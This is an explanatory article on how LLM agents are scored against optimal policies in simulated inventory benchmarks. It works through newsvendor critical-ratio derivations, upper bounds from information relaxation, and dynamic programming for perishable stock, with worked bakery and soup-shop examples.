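# Scoring LLM agents against optimal newsvendor and perishable-inventory policies

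## What a percentage of optimal profit claims

In an inventory problem, a seller must decide how much stock to buy before knowing how much customers will want. For some of these problems, a computer can find the best ordering rule exactly, and researchers have begun to measure AI systems against it. They let a large language model run a simulated shop, then divide the model's profit by the profit of the ordering rule they call optimal. The result is the model's *percentage of optimum*.

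*LemonadeBench* (Vyas, 2026) reports profit as a percentage of the optimum. Five OpenAI models each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 30 days, buying ingredients that spoil, setting a price and choosing opening hours. The most profitable model, o3, made $13,301. Vyas put the "theoretical optimal" profit at $18,811, so o3 earned 70.7 per cent of it. The weakest model, gpt-4.1-nano, earned 6.3 per cent.

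A score of 70.7 per cent puts o3 $5,510 short of Vyas's optimum, but a better player in its position may not have been able to earn all of that money. The optimum assumes a seller who knows from the first morning how demand responds to price, which the models had to find out by trial, so it is higher than they could reach. It also leaves out the savings from buying ingredients on cheap days, which the models were free to do, and this makes it a little too low. Whether 70.7 per cent measures o3's ability therefore depends on what o3 and the idealised seller each knew and could do, and the same is true of any score of this form.

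### Why divide by an optimum

A dollar total doesn't measure how close an agent came to the best possible result. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine for a year from a starting balance of $500. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,514.70, well ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,181.87, but these totals alone aren't enough to judge whether either model ran the business well. Astra's balance is about thirty times what it started with and about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nobody knows in advance how much a perfect year of vending would make, so there is no fixed upper endpoint for the score. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, where agents draw floor plans from photographs of apartments, does have one, and Epoch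 AI reports its scores on a scale where 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan.

Total profit also grows with the size of the shop, which makes it hard to average results over many problems. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) covers 1,320 problem instances with different demand scales, and its score divides each profit by the revenue from meeting all demand with no leftover stock. The paper calls this revenue "a very optimistic upper bound on optimal profit". Its best method with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.538. The division makes the instances comparable, but the score doesn't show how much of the remaining 46 per cent any ordering rule could have earned.

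The obvious alternative is to compare agents with people, but good human baselines are hard to get. For the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), one person with no prior knowledge of the task worked for five hours and finished with a net worth of $844.05. A single run doesn't show how much people differ, and each additional run could take hours more. Many benchmark builders don't collect a human baseline at all. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and found that 52 had none. Only one of the other 49 reports stated a time limit for its annotators. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and models. Vyas plans a human baseline for later versions of *LemonadeBench*.

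A computed optimum looks attractive as a benchmark because the same problem always gives the same number, and a new version of the problem needs only a new calculation. But the number depends on every assumption made in formulating the problem.

### The decision problem behind the number

Suppose a baker must decide before opening how many loaves to bake for the day. A loaf costs $1 to make and sells for $3, and unsold loaves are worthless at closing time. Customers are equally likely to want 10 loaves or 20. Baking 10 earns a profit of $20 in either case. Baking 20 earns $40 if customers want 20 and $10 if they want 10. The *expected profit* of a choice is the average of its possible profits, weighted by their probabilities, which is $25 for baking 20. No other quantity does better, so $25 is the optimal expected profit.

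A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the decision maker can be in, using only what the decision maker knows at the time. For the baker's one day, it is a single number. Over thirty days, it would have to cover every combination of past sales and present stock, which is why people store policies as formulas or programs rather than as lists. The *information set* is everything the decision maker has been told or has observed by the time of acting. The baker's includes the prices and the two possible demands with their probabilities, but not which demand will occur.

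The *action space* is everything the decision maker could do. Here it is the possible batch sizes, but it would be larger if the baker could also change the price or buy bread from a rival. The available actions may also depend on circumstances. For example, a baker with $12 in the till cannot bake 20 loaves. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell, 2017) uses the standard set-up, in which each state of the system has its own set of feasible actions.

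The OECD defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it partly on its own, using whatever tools its goals require. An *LLM agent* is an AI agent built on a large language model. It acts repeatedly by calling tools or returning decisions such as "order 40 lemons". The model, together with its instructions and tools, is a policy because it turns each situation into an action. Nobody wrote this policy down as a rule, and it may be random, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

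With these terms it is possible to say what an optimum is an optimum *of*. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, lists five elements of any problem in which decisions and new information alternate:

- the state, which holds everything needed to carry the problem forward, including beliefs about quantities the decision maker cannot observe;
- the decisions;
- the outside information that arrives between them, such as the day's demand;
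- the transition function, which gives the next state from the present one, the decision and the news;
- the objective, usually the expected sum of profits up to some horizon.

Powell advises modeling first and solving afterwards, because there is nothing to solve until all five elements are in place. Changing any one of them generally changes the optimum. If the baker can sell stale loaves for 50 cents each, baking 20 has an expected profit of $27.50 instead of $25. If bread keeps for two days, a leftover loaf can be sold the next day unless the bakery is about to close for a long break, so the best batch size depends on how much time remains before the closure.

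A real bakery has an optimum in this sense only after someone decides what to leave out of the model. The economist Herbert Simon made this point in his 1978 Nobel lecture, using an example from his work on factory planning with Holt, Modigliani and Muth. A company facing fluctuating demand can keep production and employment steady by holding buffer stocks, at a cost. The best balance is generally very hard to compute, but if all the costs are quadratic, the best rule is linear and the only information it requires about future sales is their expected value. Simon called such a rule optimal for the simplified world and "at best" satisfactory for the real one. Unlike Simon's factory, a simulated shop runs on rules its programmers wrote, so a solver can in principle use exactly the same rules, but whether it does depends on the benchmark.

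### When the optimum bounds the agent

Call the formula or program that computes the optimum the solver. Let A be the set of policies open to the agent, given what it can know and do, and let S be the set that the solver searches. Suppose that the payoffs and the dynamics are the same for both, so that any given policy has the same expected profit whoever follows it. Suppose also that every policy in A belongs to S. Then, whatever the agent does:

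expected profit of the agent ≤ best expected profit in A ≤ best expected profit in S

The first inequality follows from the definition of "best". The second holds because the best member of a collection is at least as good as the best member of any part of it. The right-hand side is the computed optimum, so under these two assumptions the agent's expected profit cannot exceed it. This holds even if the model's answers are random. An agent that bakes 10 loaves half the time and 20 the other half has an expected profit of $22.50, which is the average of the two policies' expected profits and so cannot exceed the larger of them.

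Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, give the formal version for differences in information. They start with the policies that use only what the decision maker knows at each moment, then add information. The decision maker can ignore the extra information, so every original policy remains available, and the best expected profit with it is an upper bound on the expected profit without it. In the extreme case, a planner sees all demand before ordering anything and earns the hindsight optimum. The baker's $25 is a known-distribution optimum, calculated from the probabilities of demand without knowing what demand will be. With foresight, the baker would match each batch to the day's demand and average $30.

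Both figures are valid upper bounds, but the baker can reach only one of them. Against the hindsight figure, a baker who makes no mistakes scores 83 per cent and loses the other 17 per cent because demand can't be known in advance. An optimum over S is attainable if the agent can follow at least one policy that achieves it. This is guaranteed when the containment also holds in the other direction, meaning that every policy in S is open to the agent. Brown and colleagues warn that a bound from extra information is often "quite weak" as it stands, and most of their paper concerns ways to tighten it by penalizing the solver for using information the real decision maker could not have.

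A loose upper bound is still useful. *Benchmarking & Information Relaxation*, lecture notes by Jiang, El Shar and Lai (2018), points out that a policy which earns 80 per cent of an upper bound must earn at least 80 per cent of the true optimum, since the true optimum is no larger than the bound. For example, a baker who always bakes 10 earns 67 per cent of the hindsight figure and 80 per cent of the attainable one. A high percentage of a loose bound therefore shows that the agent did well, but a low percentage is hard to interpret because the shortfall may come from the agent or from the bound.

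A solver that has the true demand pattern from the start can follow policies that the agent cannot. An agent that doesn't know which problem it is in has to use one rule for all the problems it cannot yet tell apart, while the solver can use a separate rule for each. This difference disappears if we consider only a single problem with fixed numbers, because anyone can follow an instruction like "Bake 20", and an agent might choose the best action by luck. The fair way to count is to treat the unknown demand pattern as random and average over the possibilities. Brown and colleagues do this in their inventory example, where the decision maker does not know the demand distribution and it changes over time.

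What the reference policy knows affects how much of a shortfall can be blamed on the agent. In *STOCKTAKE*, a benchmark in which models restock an electronics importer, Deb and Krishnan (2026) observe that a score measured against a reference with privileged information does not separate an agent's lack of information from its failure to act on what it knew. Their own reference policy reads the same weekly reports as the model. They acknowledge that it still has an advantage, because it is given the exact probabilities that govern the simulated world, while the models get only a description of them in words.

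The upper bound can also fail when the agent has options that the solver lacks. Suppose the solver plans one batch at dawn, as before, but the simulation lets the agent bake again at midday for $1.50 a loaf. An agent that bakes 10 loaves at dawn and another 10 only if customers still want them earns $20 on a quiet day and $35 on a busy one. Its expected profit is $27.50, or 110 per cent of the "optimum". Extra information can also push the score above 100 per cent. A model whose training data included the simulator's source code might have information about demand that is in neither the prompt nor the solver's assumptions. A score that stays above 100 per cent over many runs therefore suggests that the agent and the solver face different problems, or that the calculation contains an error.

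A single run can score above 100 per cent even under the optimal policy, because the bound applies to expected profit and a benchmark records the profit of particular runs. If the baker follows the optimal policy and bakes 20, a busy day brings in $40, which is 160 per cent of the optimum, and a quiet day brings in 40 per cent. Much of this variation cancels out over a month of trading, though how much depends on the problem. Vyas ran each model once, so the scores may still reflect some of it.

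## The single-period ordering problem and its exact solution

The baker's choice between 10 and 20 loaves is a small version of the *newsvendor problem*, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers in advance. The same problem arises with any resource when the amount needed is random and the costs of having too much or too little are known (Porteus, 2008, *The Newsvendor Problem*). Anyone who has the demand distribution can work out the optimal order by hand, which makes the problem a natural first test for LLM agents. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the simplest of five inventory environments and has each model order in 20 successive rounds.

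### Deriving the optimal order

Suppose each unit costs c and sells for p, and any unit left over at the end of the period has a *salvage value* of s, which is less than c. Let q be the order quantity, D the demand, and F(x) the probability that demand is x or less.

The *underage cost*, p − c, is the profit a seller loses by ordering one unit too few. The *overage cost*, c − s, is the loss from ordering one unit too many, which equals what the seller paid for the unit minus what it sells for as a leftover.

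Now suppose the seller has already decided on q units and is considering one more. The extra unit sells only if demand exceeds q, which has probability 1 − F(q). Its expected contribution to profit is therefore

(p − c) × [1 − F(q)] − (c − s) × F(q)

Lecture slides from MIT Sloan call this the expected additional profit and give the obvious advice, which is to keep adding units while it is positive. The advice is safe because F(q) never falls as q grows, so each additional unit is worth no more than the one before it. Once a unit fails to pay for itself, no later unit will. If demand can take any value in a range, the seller should stop where the expected contribution is exactly zero, and rearranging gives

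F(q*) = (p − c) / [(p − c) + (c − s)] = (p − c) / (p − s)

The right-hand side is the *critical ratio*, the underage cost divided by the sum of the underage and overage costs. The optimal order q* meets all demand with this probability. If a missed sale costs three times as much as a leftover unit, the critical ratio is 0.75, and the seller should order enough to meet all demand in three periods out of four.

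Calculus leads to the same place and shows the shape of the whole profit curve. Leftover stock equals the order minus sales, so expected profit is

Π(q) = (p − s) × E[min(q, D)] − (c − s) × q

where E[min(q, D)] is expected sales. A slightly larger order raises sales only when demand exceeds q, so the derivative of expected sales is 1 − F(q). The derivative of profit is then (p − s)[1 − F(q)] − (c − s), which is zero at the critical ratio. The second derivative is −(p − s) times the probability density of demand at q, and this is never positive. The profit curve therefore has one hill and no lesser peaks where a seller adjusting the order step by step could get stuck.

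Some papers, such as *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012), minimize expected cost instead of maximizing expected profit. For any demand D, profit equals (p − c) × D, minus the underage cost of every missed sale and the overage cost of every leftover unit. The first term is what a seller with perfect foresight would earn, and it doesn't depend on the order. The order that maximizes expected profit therefore also minimizes the expected sum of the underage and overage costs. Zhao and colleagues use this equivalence in their experiment. One version of their prompt asks the model to maximize expected profit, and another asks it to minimize the shortfall from the expected profit under perfect information. Both versions have the same right answer, so a consistent difference between a model's orders under the two must come from the wording.

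### Whole units, normal demand and salvage value

When demand comes in whole units, F rises in jumps and may never equal the critical ratio. The optimal order is then the smallest q for which F(q) is at least the ratio. For the baker, who earns $2 on a sale and loses $1 on a leftover, the ratio is 2/3. Ten loaves are enough half the time and 20 are always enough, so the baker should order 20, as direct calculation showed.

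In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and marks down any left after Christmas to $40, a price at which they always sell. The underage cost is $25, the overage cost is $15, and the critical ratio is 0.625. Demand is at most 5 with probability 0.20, at most 6 with probability 0.45, at most 7 with probability 0.75, and never more than 8. The shop should order 7 ornaments, the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least 0.625. The marginal argument confirms this, because the seventh ornament adds $7 to expected profit and an eighth would reduce it by $5.

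If F(q) exactly equals the ratio at some whole number q, the next unit adds nothing to expected profit, so ordering q or q + 1 units is equally good. A benchmark that accepts only one of these quantities as correct would wrongly penalize an agent for choosing the other, a problem that scoring by expected profit avoids.

For demand that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the optimal order is

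q* = μ + zσ

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability equal to the critical ratio. A ratio of 0.5 gives z = 0 and an order equal to mean demand. Higher ratios call for more than the mean and lower ones for less.

Salvage value can determine whether the optimal order is above or below mean demand. Slides from Seoul National University describe a wetsuit that the company O'Neill buys for $110 and sells for $190, and leftovers sell for $90. Demand is normal with mean 3,192 and standard deviation 1,181. A leftover suit loses $20 and a sale earns $80, so the critical ratio is 0.8, z is about 0.84 and the optimal order is about 4,186 suits. If leftovers were worthless, the ratio would fall to 0.42 and the optimal order to about 2,957. A solver that ignored salvage value would therefore recommend about 1,200 suits too few.

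### From bank reserves to inventory

The economist Francis Edgeworth studied a problem of this form, with cash in place of stock, in *The mathematical theory of banking*, a paper read to the British Association in 1886 and printed in 1888. He considered how much a bank should hold in reserve when depositors' withdrawals are random. According to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), the newsvendor model originated in this banking application, and Arrow and two co-authors later formalized it for inventories in general.

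That later work is Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*. Their one-period model is richer than the one above. It allows a discount for large orders, a cost of storage and a penalty for running out, which may include both a lump sum and an amount for each unit of unmet demand. (As an example of a very high penalty, they quote Richard III offering his kingdom for a horse.) Setting the derivative of expected loss to zero gives a condition that balances the marginal cost of stock against its marginal expected benefit. Without the bulk discount and the lump-sum penalty, it becomes

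1 − F(S*) = (unit cost + storage cost) / (unit revenue + penalty per unit short)

where S* is the best stock level. This is the critical ratio again, stated as the probability of running out.

Arrow and colleagues observed that some earlier writers had chosen an acceptable probability of running out without relating it to costs. Any such choice implies a ratio between the cost of a missed sale and the cost of a leftover, which can be calculated from the formula. A manager who insists on meeting all demand 95 per cent of the time is acting as if a missed sale cost 19 times as much as a leftover. Arrow and colleagues recommended this check for organizations such as hospitals and navies, which can only estimate roughly what a shortage would cost them.

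### An example with a high and a low margin

Suppose a product sells for $12, leftovers are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. In the high-margin case, a unit costs $3, so the critical ratio is 9/12, or 0.75. In the low-margin case, a unit costs $9, so the ratio is 0.25. Schweitzer and Cachon gave human subjects products with the same two ratios in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem* (2000), according to *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* by Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023). Zhao and colleagues also use a unit cost of $3 for their high-margin product.

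Under this distribution F(q) is q/300, so the optimal orders are 225 and 75. Expected sales from an order of q are q − q²/600, which makes expected profit

Π(q) = (12 − c) × q − q²/50

At the optimum the high-margin product earns $1,012.50 and the low-margin product earns $112.50. A seller who always knew demand in advance would average $1,350 and $450.

Dividing Π(q) by its maximum gives the percentage of optimum for any order. The derivative of Π is zero at q*, so 12 − c must equal q*/25. Substituting this into the profit formula gives Π(q) = (2q*q − q²)/50, and the maximum is q*²/50. The ratio is

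Π(q) / Π(q*) = (2q*q − q²) / q*² = 1 − [(q − q*)/q*]²

The score therefore depends only on the percentage gap between the order and the optimum. An order 10 per cent too high or too low earns 99 per cent of optimal profit, and one 30 per cent off earns 91 per cent. The formula holds for any price, cost and salvage value, as long as demand is uniform from zero to some maximum and the order does not exceed that maximum.

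| Order | Profit at cost $3 | Share of optimum | Profit at cost $9 | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $562.50 | 56% | $112.50 | 100% |
| 100 | $700.00 | 69% | $100.00 | 89% |
| 150 | $900.00 | 89% | $0.00 | 0% |
| 200 | $1,000.00 | 99% | −$200.00 | −178% |
| 225 | $1,012.50 | 100% | −$337.50 | −300% |
| 300 | $900.00 | 89% | −$900.00 | −800% |

An agent that ignores costs and always orders mean demand, 150 units, scores 89 per cent on the high-margin product and zero on the low-margin one. In both cases, the order is 75 units from the optimum and expected profit is exactly $112.50 below the maximum. The scores differ because that shortfall is a ninth of the maximum profit for the high-margin product and all of it for the low-margin one.

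An agent that ordered at random, with every quantity from 0 to 300 equally likely, would average a profit of $750 a round on the high-margin product, which is 74 per cent of the optimum. On the low-margin product, it would lose an average of $150 a round. A percentage of the optimum on a high-margin problem therefore means little without a naive policy's score for comparison.

### Why large errors can cost little

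The expected profit curve is nearly flat around the optimal order q*, because the units there roughly break even. A unit just beyond q* sells slightly less often than it must to break even, so ordering it by mistake costs very little on average. Losses build up only as the order moves further from q*.

If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the price is $10, the unit cost is $4 and there is no salvage value, then the critical ratio is 0.6 and the optimal order is about 105. The best expected profit under normal demand is (p − c)μ − (p − s)σφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, which is about $523 here. An agent that orders 130 buys about 25 units too many, an error of nearly a quarter. The extra units cost about $100 and add about $51 to expected revenue, so expected profit falls only to $474, or 91 per cent of the optimum. An order of 80, about 25 units too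 few, earns 89 per cent of the optimum.

Ordering the mean in this problem earns 99.5 per cent of the optimal expected profit. Bricker (2001), in *Newsboy Problem*, gives a similar example, with a price of $100, a cost of $50, a salvage value of $20 and demand uniform between 50 and 150. The optimal order of 112.5 earns an expected $4,062.50, and ordering the mean of 100 earns $4,000, or 98.5 per cent of that. Bricker calls the $62.50 difference the *value of the stochastic solution*, meaning what the seller gains by accounting for uncertain demand instead of planning for the average. It is small here partly because the first 50 units are certain to sell, so any order of at least 50 earns the profit on them.

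A score in the nineties on problems like these doesn't show that an agent found the critical ratio or even tried to. The order quantity is more informative. If the answer is 105, an agent that orders 130 has probably not solved the problem, whatever its profit. An agent that orders 105 and also moves to the right quantity when the cost changes probably has. Scores on low-margin problems better separate agents that solve the problem from those that don't, because the optimal profit is small compared with the money at risk. For the same reason, these scores can be very large negative percentages, and a few of them can dominate an average.

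### What the formula assumes

*Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) starts from the standard newsvendor model, in which the seller plans separately for each product over a single period, receives the order before selling starts, charges a fixed price and loses any unsold stock. The following list combines these assumptions with those in Arrow and colleagues' paper.

- The seller knows the probability distribution of demand, though not the demand itself.
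- The price is fixed, and the seller has no other way to influence demand, such as advertising.
- There is one order, which arrives before the first customer. The seller cannot buy more later.
- Nothing carries over. Leftovers have no value beyond their salvage value, and customers who find the shelf empty do not come back for the product in a later period.
- Costs are proportional to quantities, with no bulk discount and no lump-sum penalty for running out.
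- Products do not compete for space or for a limited budget.
- The seller is *risk-neutral*, which means caring only about expected profit and not about how much profit varies.

Some of these assumptions are easy to satisfy in a simulation, where the programmer can fix the price and discard the leftovers. The assumption that the agent knows the demand distribution is harder to satisfy, because the benchmark has to supply it to the agent. In a real business the distribution is an estimate. The wetsuit figures come from O'Neill's record of earlier forecasts, in which actual demand averaged 99.75 per cent of the forecast with a standard deviation of 36.9 percentage points. Demand for one women's suit reached only 57 per cent of its forecast. Arrow and colleagues also assumed that the seller had estimated the distribution from past samples, and they left open how to revise the order as new observations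 arrived.

The order q* is optimal for a risk-neutral seller, but a cautious seller has a reason to order less. *Fuzzy Gaussian mixture optimization of the newsvendor problem* (2021) shows that the variance of profit rises with the order quantity. In the high-margin example, cutting the order from 225 to 150 lowers expected profit by 11 per cent and the standard deviation of profit by 35 per cent, from about $893 to $581. The chance of losing money falls from about 19 per cent to 12.5 per cent. A seller whose business could not survive a bad month might reasonably prefer 150. A benchmark that scores the order against optimal expected profit would count this preference as an error, which is fair only if the instructions told the agent to maximize expected profit.

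Schweitzer and Cachon's subjects ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one. Risk aversion could explain the first result but not the second, because it predicts orders below the optimum for both products. Schweitzer and Cachon also ruled out several other explanations, including loss aversion and a dislike of waste. The pattern did fit a preference for reducing the gap between the order and the eventual demand, which pulls orders toward the middle of the demand range.

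If the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, the critical ratio has no distribution to act on. In 1958 Herbert Scarf found the best order for this case by supposing that the true distribution is the least favorable one consistent with those two numbers. With no salvage value, Scarf's order is

q = μ + (σ/2) × [√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))]

provided that c × (1 + σ²/μ²) is no greater than p. If it is greater, the rule is to order nothing. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) gives a shorter proof and extends the rule to other cases, among them a second chance to buy and a fixed charge for placing an order.

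The rule often loses little profit. In the normal example it gives an order of 104, against an optimum of 105 for a seller who knows the full distribution. In the uniform example, with a standard deviation of about 86.6, it gives 200 for the high-margin product and 100 for the low-margin one, which earn 99 and 89 per cent of the optimum. The low-margin product is exactly at the rule's limit, where an order of 100 has an expected profit of zero against the least favorable distribution. A seller using Scarf's criterion would therefore be indifferent between ordering 100 and ordering nothing, and ordering nothing would score zero against the known-distribution optimum.

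## Perishable stock and dynamic programming

The newsvendor formula assumes that nothing carries over to the next period, but many goods last longer than that. A seller with milk left tonight can sell it tomorrow and needs to buy less in the morning, so today's best order depends on later orders. *Dynamic programming* solves such a problem exactly by working backwards from the last period and storing the value of every situation the seller could be in. A computer can do this in moments for a small problem, but a large one has too many situations to store, so some benchmark builders compare agents' profits with those of a simpler rule instead.

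### Why the single-period formula fails

The critical ratio requires a known salvage value for each leftover unit. When goods last several periods, a leftover unit is worth whatever it adds to later profit. That value depends on how many other units remain, when they expire and what the seller would otherwise buy, so finding it requires solving the rest of the problem first.

Suppose a shop sells tubs of soup for two days. A tub costs $4, sells for $10 and keeps for two days, counting the day it arrives. Orders arrive immediately, before the shop opens. Each day, demand is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 tubs, regardless of demand the day before, and customers who find the shelf empty do not come back. Soup left at the end of the second day is worthless.

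If the soup kept for only one day, the critical ratio would be 0.6. Demand is at most 1 with probability 2/3, so the shop would order 1 tub and expect to earn $2.67 a day. But a single tub left over from day one is worth $4 on day two, because it saves the shop from buying another. Being left with one tub therefore costs nothing, and the shop no longer has a reason to order only 1 on the first day. A second leftover tub sells only if demand is 2, so it adds $3.33 to expected revenue, which is less than the $4 it cost. Because the two leftover tubs have different values, no single salvage value would make the formula work here.

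### The state and the Bellman equation

Total stock isn't enough to describe the state of a shop that sells perishable goods. Ten tubs that expire tonight and ten that keep for a week call for different orders. The state therefore lists the stock by remaining life, together with any orders in transit and when they are due. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies*, use this kind of state in a model where each period runs as follows:

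1. The seller sees the state and places an order.
2. The order due this period arrives with its full life ahead of it. If there is no lead time, this is the order just placed.
3. Customers buy, and the oldest stock goes first.
4. Unsold units in their last period of life expire.
5. Every remaining unit loses one period of life, and every order in transit moves one period closer.

Let x₁ be the number of units with one period of life left, x₂ the number with two, and so on, counting the new delivery. If demand is D, the number of units left in class j after selling is

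[xⱼ − [D − (x₁ + … + xⱼ₋₁)]⁺]⁺

where [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The inner bracket is the demand that older stock did not satisfy. Whatever remains in class 1 expires, and whatever remains in class j becomes next period's class j − 1.

Let V_t(s) be the best expected profit from period t to the end, starting in state s. If p is the price, c the unit cost and a the order, the *Bellman equation* is

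V_t(s) = max over a of E[p × sales − c × a + V_{t+1}(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, the expectation is over this period's demand, and V is zero after the last period. Charges for storage or disposal would go inside the bracket too. The equation splits a long plan into a choice of today's order and a single number for everything that follows, on the assumption that the seller acts optimally from then on.

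*Backward induction* solves the equation one period at a time, starting from the last. That period has no later periods to consider, so the solver finds the best order for every possible state and stores the resulting profit. It then moves back one period. For each state and possible order, it works out which state each level of demand would lead to, looks up the stored values of those states, and averages them over demand. It stores the best order and its value for each state, then repeats the process for the period before. Many different histories can lead to the same state, but the solver handles each state only once per period.

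A business with no closing date has no last period to start from. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (Fathi and Lee, 2026) uses the standard version for this case, in which a discount factor makes each period's costs count slightly less than the previous period's. The same function V then appears on both sides of the equation. A solver can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor, which is less than one.

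Researchers worked out the theory for perishable goods in the 1970s. *Optimal ordering policies for a product that perishes in two periods* (Nahmias and Pierskalla, 1973) studies a two-period lifetime, the shortest for which age matters. It charges each order for the stock expected to expire one period later and proves that the resulting cost is convex in the order quantity, so a solver that adjusts the order step by step cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. *Optimal Ordering Policies for Perishable Inventory—II* (Nahmias, 1975) extends the analysis to goods that last exactly m periods, with charges for ordering, holding, shortages and expired stock. *Optimal Ordering Policy for a Perishable Commodity with Fixed Lifetime* (Fries, 1975) follows units from purchase until they are sold or spoil, and derives the optimal policy recursively.

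Nahmias (1977) showed that Fries' model and a discounted version of Nahmias' own model have the same optimal policy whenever more periods remain than the product's lifetime. The result does not guarantee that they agree closer to the end. For a simulated shop that closes after 30 days, a solver and a simulator can therefore have different optimal orders in the final days if they treat those days differently.

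### A two-day problem solved by hand

The soup shop's state is a single number, the tubs left from the day before, because new tubs arrive only after the shop places its order. Backward induction starts with day two:

| Tubs left from day one | Best order on day two | Expected profit on day two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2.67 |
| 1 | 0 | $6.67 |
| 2 or more | 0 | $10.00 |

On day one the shelf is empty. If the shop orders 2 tubs, it pays $8 and expects to sell 1 for $10, which leaves $2 on the day. It then starts day two with 2, 1 or 0 tubs, each with probability 1/3, and the average of the three stored values is $6.44. The total is $8.44. The same calculation for the other orders gives:

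| Order on day one | Expected profit on day one | Expected profit on day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | $2.67 | $2.67 |
| 1 | $2.67 | $4.00 | $6.67 |
| 2 | $2.00 | $6.44 | $8.44 |
| 3 | −$2.00 | $8.89 | $6.89 |

The optimal policy is to order 2 tubs on the first day and 1 on the second day only if the shelf is empty. Marginal reasoning gives the same answer. The second tub brings in $10 if first-day demand is 2. If demand is 1, it is the only leftover and is worth $4. If demand is 0, it is one of two leftovers and adds $3.33. Its average value is $5.78, which is $1.78 more than it costs.

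An agent that orders the newsvendor quantity of 1 on day one and then acts optimally earns $6.67, or 79 per cent of the optimum. One that orders 1 every morning, regardless of the stock it already has, earns $6.44, or 76 per cent. The first agent loses about a fifth of the optimal profit by wrongly treating day one as a newsvendor problem. In the last section's examples, the profit curve was so flat that an error of nearly a quarter in the order lost only about a tenth of the profit.

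A benchmark builder could make the same mistake when computing the denominator. Two separate newsvendor problems are worth $5.33 in total, so a benchmark that used this figure as its optimum would score a perfect agent at 158 per cent. The agent that ordered 1 each morning would score 121 per cent, and a reader could not tell from the result that it had ignored its leftovers.

### Selling the oldest or the newest stock first

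No tub in the two-day problem can expire before the shop closes, so the order in which tubs sell doesn't matter until a third day is added. With the oldest soup sold first, three days are worth $12.81 under the optimal policy, compared with $14.44 if the soup never spoiled.

Now suppose customers take the freshest tub, as shoppers often do when they can reach the back of the shelf. On the middle day, the shop might have one old tub and order one new one. If a single customer comes under oldest-first selling, they take the old tub and the new one is left for the last day. Under newest-first selling, they take the new tub and the old one expires that evening. The last two days are then worth $10.00 instead of $11.33, and the three-day optimum falls to $12.37.

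In this example, the best order under both rules is 2 tubs when the shelf is empty on either of the first two days, and 1 tub on the middle day if one old tub remains, but the value of these orders depends on the rule. A solver that assumed oldest-first selling would therefore give a perfect agent 97 per cent in a simulator where customers take the freshest tub. If the solver assumed freshest-first selling and the simulator sold the oldest tub first, the agent would score 104 per cent. To interpret a score within a few points of 100, a reader needs to know which rule each program uses.

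### How the state space grows

If goods last m days and orders arrive with no lead time, the state consists of m − 1 numbers, one for the stock in each age class except the newest, which is always empty when the seller places an order. A two-day life therefore needs only one number. If each class can hold from 0 to 300 units, there are 301 to the power m − 1 states, so each extra day of life multiplies the number of states by 301.

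| Life in periods | Age classes to record | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 301 |
| 3 | 2 | 90,601 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 million |
| 5 | 4 | 8.2 billion |
| 7 | 6 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

Storing the values for a seven-period life would take about six petabytes for each period of the horizon, at eight bytes per value. For each state, the solver would also have to try up to 301 order quantities against every possible demand. Each period of lead time would multiply the number of states by another 301, if orders in transit can take the same range of quantities. Two products with seven-period lives that share a budget or a shelf would have about 5 × 10²⁹ states between them, because the solver would have to consider every combination of their individual states.

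Some of these states are irrelevant, since a sensible seller would never hold 300 units of every age. Fathi and Lee limit total stock, including orders in transit, to an amount highly likely to cover demand over the lead time. Capping total stock at 300 units would cut the number of states in the seven-period case by a factor of nearly 700, but about a trillion would remain. Computing exact optima is therefore practical when shelf lives are short and quantities are small, as it is for the small lost-sales problems that some researchers solve exactly to grade code written by language models.

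### Tuned rules and what they lose

The most common substitute is a *base-stock policy*, in which the seller orders enough each period to raise stock on hand and on order to a fixed target. The target is the only number to choose, and a computer can find the best one by simulating many. In the three-day soup problem with oldest-first selling, the best fixed target is 2, which earns $12.22, or 95 per cent of the optimum. The shortfall comes entirely from the last day, when the policy still fills the shelf to 2. A target that drops to 1 on the last day earns the optimal $12.81.

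A deeper weakness of base-stock policies is that they ignore the age of stock. Suppose the soup keeps for three days and costs $7, two days remain in the planning horizon, and one tub is on the shelf. If that tub expires tonight, ordering another raises expected profit by $0.78. If it keeps until tomorrow, ordering another lowers expected profit by $0.33. A rule that counts only total stock places the same order in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

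Chen and colleagues searched for short formulas that account for age. In their system, a language model proposes changes to a formula, and a numerical program fits its constants to each problem and measures the cost. For perishable goods with no lead time, one formula it found is a base-stock rule that gives less weight to units in their last period of life. Another subtracts more from the order when the stock on hand is fresher, and caps the result. Both make the kind of adjustment needed for the $7 soup.

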